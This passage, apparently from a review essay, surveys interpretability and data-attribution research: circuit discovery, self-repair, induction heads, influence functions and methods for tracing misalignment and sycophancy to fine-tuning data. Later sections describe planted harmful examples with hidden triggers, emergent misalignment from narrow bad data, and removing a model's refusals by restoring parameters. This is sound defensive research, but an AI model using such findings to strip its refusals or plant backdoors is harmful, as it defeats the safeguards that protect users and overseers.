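Ameisen and colleagues calculate direct effects with the attention weights held fixed at their values for that prompt. This seriously limits what the graph can explain about the induction pattern. It could show information about "box" moving from position 2 to position 5, but not why the induction head attends to position 2. The matching step, which is the most important part of the explanation, would be missing.

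Yavuz describes how the interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle that required two steps of reasoning. When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

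This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show how many of the neurons are needed. Yavuz investigated this in three smaller models with similar questions, such as one that leads from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it was when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The models then began their answers with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Replacing the activity of random neurons never changed which answer the models preferred.

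Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subsets that changed the preferred answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. Copying these neurons' activity from an unrelated two-step question also considerably weakened the preference for the right answer. Part of the effect was therefore general disruption, and the neurons do not simply encode "Simba".

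### When other parts compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance if other parts make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

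*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when an individual attention head is disabled. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 2.0 but disabling it lowers the score by only 1.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.8. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, although it was usually incomplete.

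Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or feed-forward layers after them. One possible explanation is that the model rescales the final vector before calculating its scores. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that this could hide the importance of individual heads when several do similar work.

If ablating an attention head has little effect, the head may be irrelevant or it may be replaceable by other heads. A small leave-one-out effect for a training example is ambiguous in the same way. Removing groups of heads can distinguish these cases, but a model with n heads has 2ⁿ possible groups, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model.

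Researchers therefore use faster methods to find circuits. Some methods estimate each component's effect from gradients, which can be inaccurate. Others learn which components to keep. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trained a ranking of components to work well for circuits of every size. The method scored 5.6 on a standard benchmark for locating circuits, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

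### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with better search methods, there may be more than one circuit to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They looked for sets of edges that let the model rank "Mary" above "John" with every other edge switched off. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

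The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. They conclude that a model can have many mechanisms for one task, and that a discovered circuit is one of several valid explanations. They distinguish these alternative circuits from self-repair, which begins only after an ablation, because they believe the circuits are active during normal operation.

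The evidence for that last claim is limited. Each circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is switched off, but this doesn't show how much the intact model relies on it. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still active. The 96 shared edges may be crucial, or the other edges may interfere. Either way, the two circuits don't seem to be independent mechanisms that can each take over from the other.

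Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer a different interpretation based on the induction pattern. Their models read six tokens, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and had to predict the sixth. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average edge overlap was 39% between circuits for tokens of similar frequency and 37% between circuits for tokens of different frequency.

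These differences in structure had little effect on what the circuits could do. Edges that appeared in only one condition (such as the one with rare tokens) improved performance in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The largest model had 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads, all of which belonged to the core that every condition shared.

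Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had found different versions of the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the rules. They didn't test for differences at finer levels, such as individual features within a component.

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. When Chen and colleagues repeated their search 20 times, the resulting circuits shared only 11 edges, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone achieved 86.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are individually dispensable, because removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. It is puzzling that removing a second edge matters so much,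 because the three edges form a single path and removing one already breaks it.

Small groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. Yavuz's full group of 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results.

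### When the circuit depends on the examples

When Chen and colleagues prevented their search from using the three edges, it found no good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. The edges seemed essential only because the dataset contained both types of sentence.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by combining two unrelated tasks, addition and identifying which object was in which box. Their score is 1 if a circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. Each task's circuit scored badly on the other task (0.12 and −0.17), but a single circuit from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on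 addition and 0.70 on the boxes. This circuit mostly combined edges from the two separate circuits.

Different versions of the same task can also have different circuits. Rai and colleagues changed details such as the wording or the number of items, then tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They propose grouping examples by the edges that matter for each one before searching for a circuit.

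The induction pattern was an exception, with all nine pairs transferring in both directions. The test was small, covering three versions of the task in each of three models, but the result is consistent with the shared core that Makou and colleagues found. The induction circuit is probably an unusually favourable case for structural explanation.

The circuit found also depends on the search method and the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

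Li and Subramani also found a trade-off between consistency and specificity. When one method built circuits from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, typically 89% of the circuit for a single example also belonged to the general circuit for the task. However, disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own (a difference of 0.7 percentage points). When the circuits were built from neurons, the damage was much more specific to the task, but the overlap between the circuits for individual examples and the general circuit fell to about 4%. A circuit made of large components may therefore mostly contain what the model needs for any task, and one made of neurons may describe only a few examples well.

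### What a circuit diagram leaves out

For the input "red box blue cup red", a circuit diagram can show how the previous-token head and the induction head work together, but not which training documents led them to form. The diagram could be the same whether the model learned to copy by training on novels, computer code or tables of football results.

Disabling the induction head also can't show whether other data would have produced the same circuit. A model trained on different data might have formed the same head or found another way to copy. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learn induction from a synthetic dataset, even with a context of only four tokens, so ordinary text may be just one of many sources that can teach it.

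Comparing a model before and after training reveals more about where a behaviour came from. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Restoring 1% of its parameters to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals and preserved its other abilities. This shows which parameter changes the refusals depend on, but not which fine-tuning examples caused those changes or whether the model would have learned to refuse without those examples.

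## Whether test loss can reveal internal structure

The loss on a query depends only on the model's output, regardless of which components produced it. An influence score may therefore leave out the circuit, which a circuit diagram shows without including the training data.

### Equal loss, different solutions

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a model's performance on familiar data does not show what the model has learned. Their subject is AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so they affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

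1. The training data do not single out one solution, because many settings of the parameters have equally low loss.
2. Some of these settings solve the task in different ways, and so give different outputs on inputs unlike the training data.
3. The differences in output come from differences in the algorithms and representations inside the model.
4. Anyone who wants to know how a model will behave in new situations therefore has to study its internal structure as well as its test results.

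Researchers call the first problem underspecification. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Goodfire, 2026), training does not distinguish between two features that reduce the loss equally well. A model that screens résumés could therefore come to rely on a candidate's gender.

The third premise is hard to deny, since two copies of one architecture can give different outputs only if their parameters differ. But the premise isn't enough to support the conclusion, because studying the internals helps only if researchers can recognise the difference that matters and work out what the model will do because of it.

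Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training might settle on the wrong solution even when the data do favour the right one. They take this from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a simple solution A competes with a complex solution B that has slightly lower loss. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

log odds of A over B ≈ (extra complexity of B) × log n − (extra loss of A) × n

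The local learning coefficient measures complexity here, and it is lower when many small parameter changes leave the loss almost unchanged. If the simple solution, A, has a loss 0.01 higher than B's, and B's coefficient is higher by 5, A remains more probable until n reaches about 4,200. A loss gap that small would be easy to overlook. This is only a hypothesis about real networks, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later.

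If two solutions have the same loss on a query, a training example could lower that loss by strengthening either one, and its influence score would not show which. For example, a repetitive passage might lower the loss on a repeated English sentence by improving either the heads that copy single tokens or the separate heads that copy whole words by meaning.

### A model with two parameters

The three-point example shows the problem if the model predicts u + v instead of a single number w. The training data are still 1, 2 and 6, so the training loss is lowest wherever u + v = 3. The settings (3, 0) and (0, 3), for example, both predict 3 and have the same loss of 0.5 on the test point at 4.

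The curvature of the training loss is 6 in the direction that raises u and v equally. It is zero in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the Hessian has no inverse without damping. The test point's gradient is (−1, −1) and the gradient for the training point 6 is (−3, −3). Both lie along the curved direction, where the damped inverse simply divides by 6 + λ:

influence of 6 = −(−1, −1) · (−3, −3) / (6 + λ) = −6/(6 + λ)

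The two settings give the same result because only the sum of u and v appears in the calculation. An ablation distinguishes them immediately:

| Setting (u, v) | Test loss | Influence of the point 6 | Test loss with u set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.5 | −6/(6 + λ) | 8 |
| (0, 3) | 0.5 | −6/(6 + λ) | 0.5 |

In the first setting, removing u lowers the prediction to 0 and raises the loss to ½(0 − 4)² = 8. In the second, u contributes nothing, so removing it changes neither the prediction nor the loss.

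Models with equal losses can have different influence scores. If the model predicts u × v, the settings (3, 1) and (√3, √3) both predict 3, but the influence of the point 6 is −30/(30 + λ) in the first and −18/(18 + λ) in the second. With λ = 1, these are −0.97 and −0.95. The scores differ even though setting u to zero changes the prediction to 0 in both. Influence depends on gradients, which depend on how the model computes its output, so a score carries some information about the internals, but a single number isn't enough to interpret that information.

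### When two models agree on every input

No user could tell the models (3, 0) and (0, 3) apart. Further training would also change their predictions identically, because u and v always have the same gradient. The difference would matter only to someone who wanted to alter u directly, perhaps by deleting it to make the model smaller.

In real networks it can matter more. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw one picture. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel it can receive. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images together over many generations. Another was trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' internal structures were very different. Changing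 one weight in the bred network made the skull's mouth open smoothly, whereas changes to the trained network's weights tended to spoil the picture.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether this affects later learning. They fine-tuned both kinds of network on one part of a picture, such as the area around the mouth, first to match an altered version and then to match the original again. Over 30 rounds, the bred network kept the rest of the skull intact while the trained network gradually corrupted it. The bred networks also did better on three other alterations, but both kinds forgot a lot when the altered picture had an arbitrary X painted on one side.

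The comparison somewhat favours the bred networks, because the four alterations came from varying their own weights. But the result also held for two alterations made with an image-editing model. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, which also suggests that their internal organisation was responsible.

So if nobody will modify a finished model, only its outputs matter. Two models with identical outputs on every input may still produce different outputs after further training. Influence functions estimate how a model responds to a change in training, so their scores could differ between two such models, as they did for u × v.

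### Counting brackets or checking nesting

It is more worrying when models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, produced this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Equal-Count:** a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
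- **Nested:** the counts must be equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones.

The string "(())" is valid under both rules, and "((()" is invalid under both. The rules give different results only for strings like "))((", and the researchers left all of these out of the training data. A model can therefore classify the training data perfectly by following either rule.

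All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed on 1,000 strings of the excluded kind. Sixty-six models accepted every one, as Equal-Count requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as Nested requires. The rest fell in between. Models with a single layer never learned Nested. Among deeper models, changing only the random starting parameters, or only the order of the data, could shift the proportion of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. Neither the content of the training data nor the accuracy on familiar strings was enough to tell which rule a model had learned.

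Influence on the loss for a familiar string would probably be no more helpful. The models classify these strings almost perfectly, so the gradients are close to zero. With damping, every training example then has almost no influence on that loss, whichever rule the model follows.

### Knowing which queries to ask

Test loss separates the rules if the query is "))((". A model that follows Nested has a low loss for the answer "invalid", while one that follows Equal-Count has a high loss. Influence scores for this query would also be useful, because they would estimate which training strings push the model towards accepting it. So the argument from equal loss holds for familiar queries but can fail for a well-chosen unfamiliar one.

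Choosing the right test set is difficult. Li and colleagues could write down the right strings because they knew both rules in advance. Even so, 18 of the single-layer models followed a third rule on the excluded strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. About 55% of the excluded strings began with a closing bracket, so these models rejected about 55% of them, and that figure alone would have suggested that they had half learned Nested. The researchers identified the third rule by comparing the models' answers on individual strings. Unfamiliar queries can therefore expose an unexpected rule if they include cases where it gives a different answer from the expected rules. But nobody has a list of the rules that a large language model might have learned, so nobody can be sure that a set of queries includes those cases.

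Could the models' internals have revealed the rule without any unfamiliar strings? Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked violations of Nested. A violation is a position where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, such as the third position in "())(". They counted a head if its attention from the end of the string clearly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

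Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the excluded strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of the strings had such a head, so the method missed some. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turned English statements into questions, the figures were 76% and 85%. The models' internals contained information about the rule that their accuracy on familiar data did not provide.

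However, the researchers knew to look for violations because they already knew the Nested rule. Researchers need to know what to look for in heads as well as in queries, though they can examine the heads without unfamiliar inputs.

The heads were also a poor guide to how the models applied the rule. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always favoured violations then became worse at rejecting the excluded strings, as one would expect. Another type of head favoured violations only when the last bracket was a violation, and favoured the other positions when it was not. Models with this type became better at rejecting the strings, so these heads had been hindering the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. The attention pattern was a good predictor, but it would not count as a mechanistic explanation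 of the rule under the criteria of Barez and colleagues, which require support from interventions.

An ablation on familiar strings would also have revealed little. It lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and excluded strings were only weakly correlated. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring interpretations of a model to predict behaviour on new data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

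### Whether testing is enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that developers can manage with testing alone, because machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of how a model's structure affects its generalisation. They reply with the history of steam engines. Early engineers worked largely by trial and error, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to keep the engines safe.

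The analogy makes it plausible that AI developers will one day need a theory, but it doesn't show that current tools for examining a model's internals add anything to testing. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* offers a more direct comparison. It introduces an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to explain it. When AI agents had to predict the results of these edits, those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

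This is good evidence for the objection, at least where a transcript contains clues to the cause of a behaviour. In the bracket task, a transcript of the model's answers to familiar strings contains no such clues, because both rules give the same answers.

A second objection is that nobody can understand the internals well enough, and the bracket task provides some evidence for this. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that even a two-layer transformer with a very simple first layer can handle nested brackets with many different attention patterns. The main requirement is that the contributions of matching brackets cancel out. This may explain why about a third of the models that rejected most of the excluded strings had no head that visibly tracked violations.

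Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found recognisable features in large language models, and that larger models might even be easier to interpret. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. Data attribution requires much less than complete understanding, though, because a researcher investigating where part of a model came from needs only one well-defined quantity that describes that part.

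### The choice of target quantity

The target in the influence formula doesn't have to be a test loss. Choosing a different target changes only the target's gradient, ∇f, in the formula. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) gives the loss on a test point only as the typical example of a target.

A different target is enough to separate the two settings of the u + v model. Let f be the test loss after setting u to zero, which is ½(v − 4)². Its gradient is (0, v − 4), so

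influence of 6 on f = 3(v − 4)/(6 + λ)

This is −12/(6 + λ) for the setting (3, 0) and −3/(6 + λ) for (0, 3). With very little damping, the values are about −2 and −0.5. More weight on the point 6 raises u and v equally, and the rise in v moves the ablated prediction closer to 4. This reduces the loss faster when the ablated prediction starts at 0 than when it starts at 3.

An internal target is useful only if it depends on the difference that the researcher wants to explain. If the target is the value of u, for example, the influence of the point 6 is 3/(6 + λ) in both settings, because the extra weight moves u by the same amount wherever u starts. The target must also be differentiable, as an attention weight and a head's contribution to a token's score both are. Chen and colleagues use both kinds of target in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

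The first calculation therefore failed to reveal internal structure because it used the ordinary test loss. Wang and Murfet (2026) make the same distinction in *Patterning*, where they write that influence functions typically target quantities at the level of predictions, such as the loss on a test point, whereas their own work targets quantities that probe the model's internals. They used such targets to choose changes to the training data that altered which bracket rule models learned. The distinction describes how researchers have typically used influence functions, not a limit on the formula.

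### One family of attribution methods

Zhang and colleagues propose treating data attribution, component attribution and feature attribution as one family, because all three assign scores to the parts of something in order to explain a model's output. They sort the methods by technique:

| Technique | Applied to training data | Applied to components |
|---|---|---|
| Remove something and observe the effect | Leave-one-out retraining | Ablation |
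| Estimate the effect from gradients | Influence functions, TracIn | Gradient estimates of an ablation's effect |
| Fit a linear approximation | TRAK | Adding up component scores to predict the effect of removing a group |

This view shows where a technique from one field might be useful in another. For example, methods that use the Hessian are common in data attribution, but Zhang and colleagues list none for component attribution. They also identify problems the fields share, such as heavy computation and results that vary between random seeds.

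They acknowledge the alternative view that the fields will do better by developing separately, since each has its own aims. Researchers in data attribution may want to compare their methods with other ways of selecting training data, and those in component attribution with ways of pruning a network. Leave-one-out retraining and ablation also aren't interchangeable, because although both remove something, they are used to answer different questions.

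The proposal is compatible with Wang and Murfet's distinction because the two concern different choices. Zhang and colleagues classify methods by what receives the credit, which may be training examples, components or parts of the input. In their definition, the thing to be explained is always the model's output. Wang and Murfet's distinction concerns what the researcher is trying to explain. Leaving out parts of the input, the two choices give four combinations:

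| What the researcher explains | Credit goes to training data | Credit goes to components |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Influence on a test loss | Effect of ablating a head on the next token |
| A component's behaviour | Influence on a head's attention score | Effect of a previous-token head on an induction head |

Zhang and colleagues come close to the lower left combination when they suggest that future research examine how neurons encode patterns in the training data. To use this combination, a researcher has to choose a component before looking for the data behind it, and a poor choice could mislead. In some of the bracket models, for example, the training strings that most influenced a violation-tracking head might have strengthened an obstacle to the Nested rule.

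## Influence functions aimed at internal components

Researchers know which attention heads complete the induction pattern and how, so these heads are a natural first target for data attribution. In mechanistic data attribution, Chen and colleagues replace the test loss with a measure of how well one chosen component performs its function.

### A head's score as the target quantity

For an induction head, the target quantity f is the amount that the head's own output adds to the score of the token it should copy, on strings of repeated random tokens. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention from each position to the one before it, again on random tokens. The formula has the usual form:

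influence of m on the head = −∇ₛf · Hₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛℓₘ

The subscript s means the derivatives cover only the head's own parameters. A higher f means a stronger head, so a passage with positive influence strengthens the head.

Restricting an influence function to one attention head's parameters means estimating how those parameters would adjust if one training passage counted slightly more while the rest of the network stayed frozen. This takes less computation but leaves out the passage's effect on other parts of the model. Grosse and colleagues made the opposite restriction when they treated the attention parameters as fixed.

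An attention head has four parameter matrices. Two determine where the head attends, and the other two determine what it copies. Chen and colleagues treated the first pair as a single block in EK-FAC because the attention weights depend on both together. A previous-token head's influence score uses only the first pair, while an induction head's score sums the influence through all four matrices.

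Influence scores from a finished model might not show how a head formed, so the researchers analysed the period of training in which the head's prefix matching score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. For the smallest model, they examined steps 1,000 to 1,999 and scored all 1,024,000 passages from those steps, since a sample could have missed rare passages that mattered.

### Deleting and duplicating passages

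Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They kept the original random seeds and data order. In some runs they removed the gradients of the most influential passages, which made up at most 10% of those they had scored. In others they inserted extra copies of these passages. (The largest model got copies of 100,000 of its 819,200 passages, or about 12%.)

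Deleting the influential passages delayed or weakened the formation of both induction heads and previous-token heads, and duplicating the passages made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random passages had little effect.

The passages that most strengthened induction heads were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX, XML files containing long encoded strings, computer code, database rows, and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". In two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the repetition was often more abstract, as in alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures. Scoring the passages for OLMo-2-7B took 384 GPU-hours. Retraining it would have taken far more, so nobody has confirmed that these passages strengthen its induction heads.

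To test whether a simple search for repetition could have found equally useful passages, the researchers built a control set. It contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential passages and was similar in other respects, such as subject area. Duplicating the influential passages had a larger effect than duplicating the control set. A target that measured only where the head attends, and ignored what it copies, picked out less effective passages.

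To test whether the influential passages worked because of their repetitive structure, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 structural patterns from the 2,000 top passages for the smallest model, then write programs that generated text with the same patterns but different content. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. This is good evidence that the passages worked because of their structure.

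The passages were not specific to one head, though. The top passages for three induction heads in the smallest model overlapped heavily with each other, but much less with those for other heads. Deleting or duplicating passages chosen for one induction head also changed the others. The method is better at finding data that promote copying in general than at explaining why one head learned to copy.

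### Why the heads formed anyway

Treated and untreated models ended with similar head scores. The selected data affected how quickly the heads formed much more than their final strength. The heads still formed without the selected passages, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the passages necessary based on the deletion runs.

Other results from the same models support this interpretation. The influential passages were spread evenly through the window, although the induction score rose sharply during one part of it. Influential passages from early, middle and late in the window were interchangeable. The induction score still rose when the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the passages in the window. They conclude that induction heads form once a model has seen enough data, and that repetitive passages make this happen sooner by providing more of the relevant signal.

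The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but removing them did not cut the head's final strength by half, because the head could learn the same thing from later passages.

The finished model probably has induction heads because text repeats throughout the corpus, not because of any particular set of documents. This agrees with the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, in which removing the training signal from every repeated pair did lasting damage to copying. Deleting a tenth of the passages, by contrast, leaves plenty of repetition in the rest. The influence ranking is still useful because it shows what kind of text to look for, and researchers could then remove that kind of text from the whole corpus.

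In the same retraining runs, data that delayed or sped up the formation of induction heads had the same effect on in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50.

This is stronger evidence than seeing the heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time in ordinary training, because the researchers caused the change. But they changed the heads only indirectly, by changing the data. Repetitive text rewards any use of context, so it could have improved in-context learning partly through other components, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The architecture experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports the same link without changing the data.

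### Influence on a direction

A single head is a poor target for a trait such as sycophancy, which affects many kinds of answer and has no known circuit. Kowal and colleagues instead use a direction v in the model's activations that represents the trait. In Concept Influence, the target quantity is the activation along that direction:

f = v · a(query)

Here a(query) is the activation vector at one chosen layer while the model processes the query. The direction can be a sparse autoencoder feature or a persona vector, a direction that seems to control a character trait. The aim is to avoid scoring training examples highly just because they share incidental words with the query.

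The method still needs queries, because the activation depends on what the model is processing. Kowal and colleagues took answers from the fine-tuned model, had another language model judge how strongly each showed the trait, and averaged the gradients for the top five. Concept Influence measures only how much these answers activate the direction, whereas an ordinary influence function would measure the loss on every word of them.

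### From Concept Influence to a projection

The full calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires an inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive a much simpler score from it in four steps.

**Dropping the Hessian.** This leaves the familiar dot product of gradients, −∇f · ∇ℓₘ. Only parameters up to the chosen layer matter now, since later ones cannot affect f. For these parameters, the chain rule splits each gradient into two parts. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how each activation changes with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations. Then

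influence of m ≈ −v · J(query) J(m)ᵀ g

**Dropping the Jacobians.** The product J(query) J(m)ᵀ shows how a parameter change that alters the activations on the training example would alter them on the query. Replacing it with the identity matrix gives

influence of m ≈ −v · g

This assumes that whatever the model learns from the example carries over unchanged to the query, even if the two texts have nothing in common.

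**Replacing the gradient with two activations.** The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more probable. One can approximate it by comparing the activations on the training response with those on the response the model would have written itself:

score of m = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

This is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues used when they introduced persona vectors in 2025. The step is an approximation based on intuition, because the difference between two activation vectors does not necessarily point in the same direction as −g.

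**Leaving out the model's own response.** Generating a response for every training prompt takes time. The simplest method, called the vector filter, uses only

score of m = v · a(training response)

The last simplification can reverse a ranking. Suppose one training response has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy direction, and the model's own response to the same prompt has a projection of 2.8. For a second example, the corresponding projections are 1.5 and 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. The projection difference ranks the second higher (1.4 against 0.2), because the model already answers the first prompt almost as sycophantically as the training response does and has little more to learn from it.

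### Filtering data that cause broad misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested all these scores on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They used four datasets, covering extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong answers to school maths problems. Each dataset was half bad examples and half harmless ones. They ranked the examples, removed various fractions from the top or bottom, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the retrained models' answers were.

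Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the traits, and training on only those examples strengthened them. Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure code dataset, and about ten times that after training on only the most influential examples. A small part of a dataset can cause much more misalignment than the whole, presumably because the harmless examples dilute its effect.

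Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. It also had extra information, a direction for the trait, so the comparison tests more than the way influence is calculated. But the researchers judged success by what the retrained models wrote rather than by their activation along that direction, so the result shows that the extra information helped identify data behind the behaviour.

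The projection methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the questions used to test the trait, as with the opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable on the wrong maths answers, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. We would expect dropping the Jacobians to cause errors here, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil. Its activations may barely project onto the evil direction, even though training on it changes how the model answers other questions.

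For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best of all on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helped.

The shortcuts are much faster. Scoring 1,000 training examples took:

| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
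| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures don't include the time to calculate the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. The projection methods also work on the original model, so a developer can use them to screen data before fine-tuning. Concept Influence needs a model that has already learned the trait.

In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.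 The method that needs the most computation is therefore not always worth using, at least when harmful examples are easy to recognise from the model's activations.

The two kinds of method also seem to measure different things. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four misalignment datasets. Concept Influence generally agreed more with the two projection methods, which use no gradients, than ordinary influence functions did. The choice of direction apparently affects the ranking a great deal, whichever method connects it to the data.

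### Comparing gradients of activations

The gradient g is also useful without a direction for the trait. In representation gradient tracing, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example by two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which represents what the model has read. The second is the gradient g at the first token of the response, which shows how the activation would have to change to produce that response. They join the two vectors and measure the similarity between a training example and an unwanted test response with

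score = cosine of the angle between their joined vectors

The method was highly accurate at finding planted data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a dataset that contained some harmful examples, then looked at the 100 training examples with the highest scores for each harmful response. On average, 99.6% of these were harmful, compared with 5.6% for an influence function and 42.5% for the best rival method. For examples with a hidden trigger that caused a particular response, the corresponding figures were 99.9%, 5.3% and 8.5%.

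These tests suit a similarity score because planted examples with the same trigger and the same kind of response probably have similar activations, so a method can find them without estimating the effect of removing them. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the size of the vectors, and so doesn't reflect how strongly an example would change the model. The method is good at finding examples that resemble a known failure. It is less clear whether it could find the cause of a failure that doesn't resemble the training data behind it, such as misalignment from wrong maths answers.

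### Refusal without a known circuit

For some behaviours, researchers have neither a known circuit nor a single direction they trust. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fit a simple model of such a behaviour and attribute changes in that model to the training data. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, using 75 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

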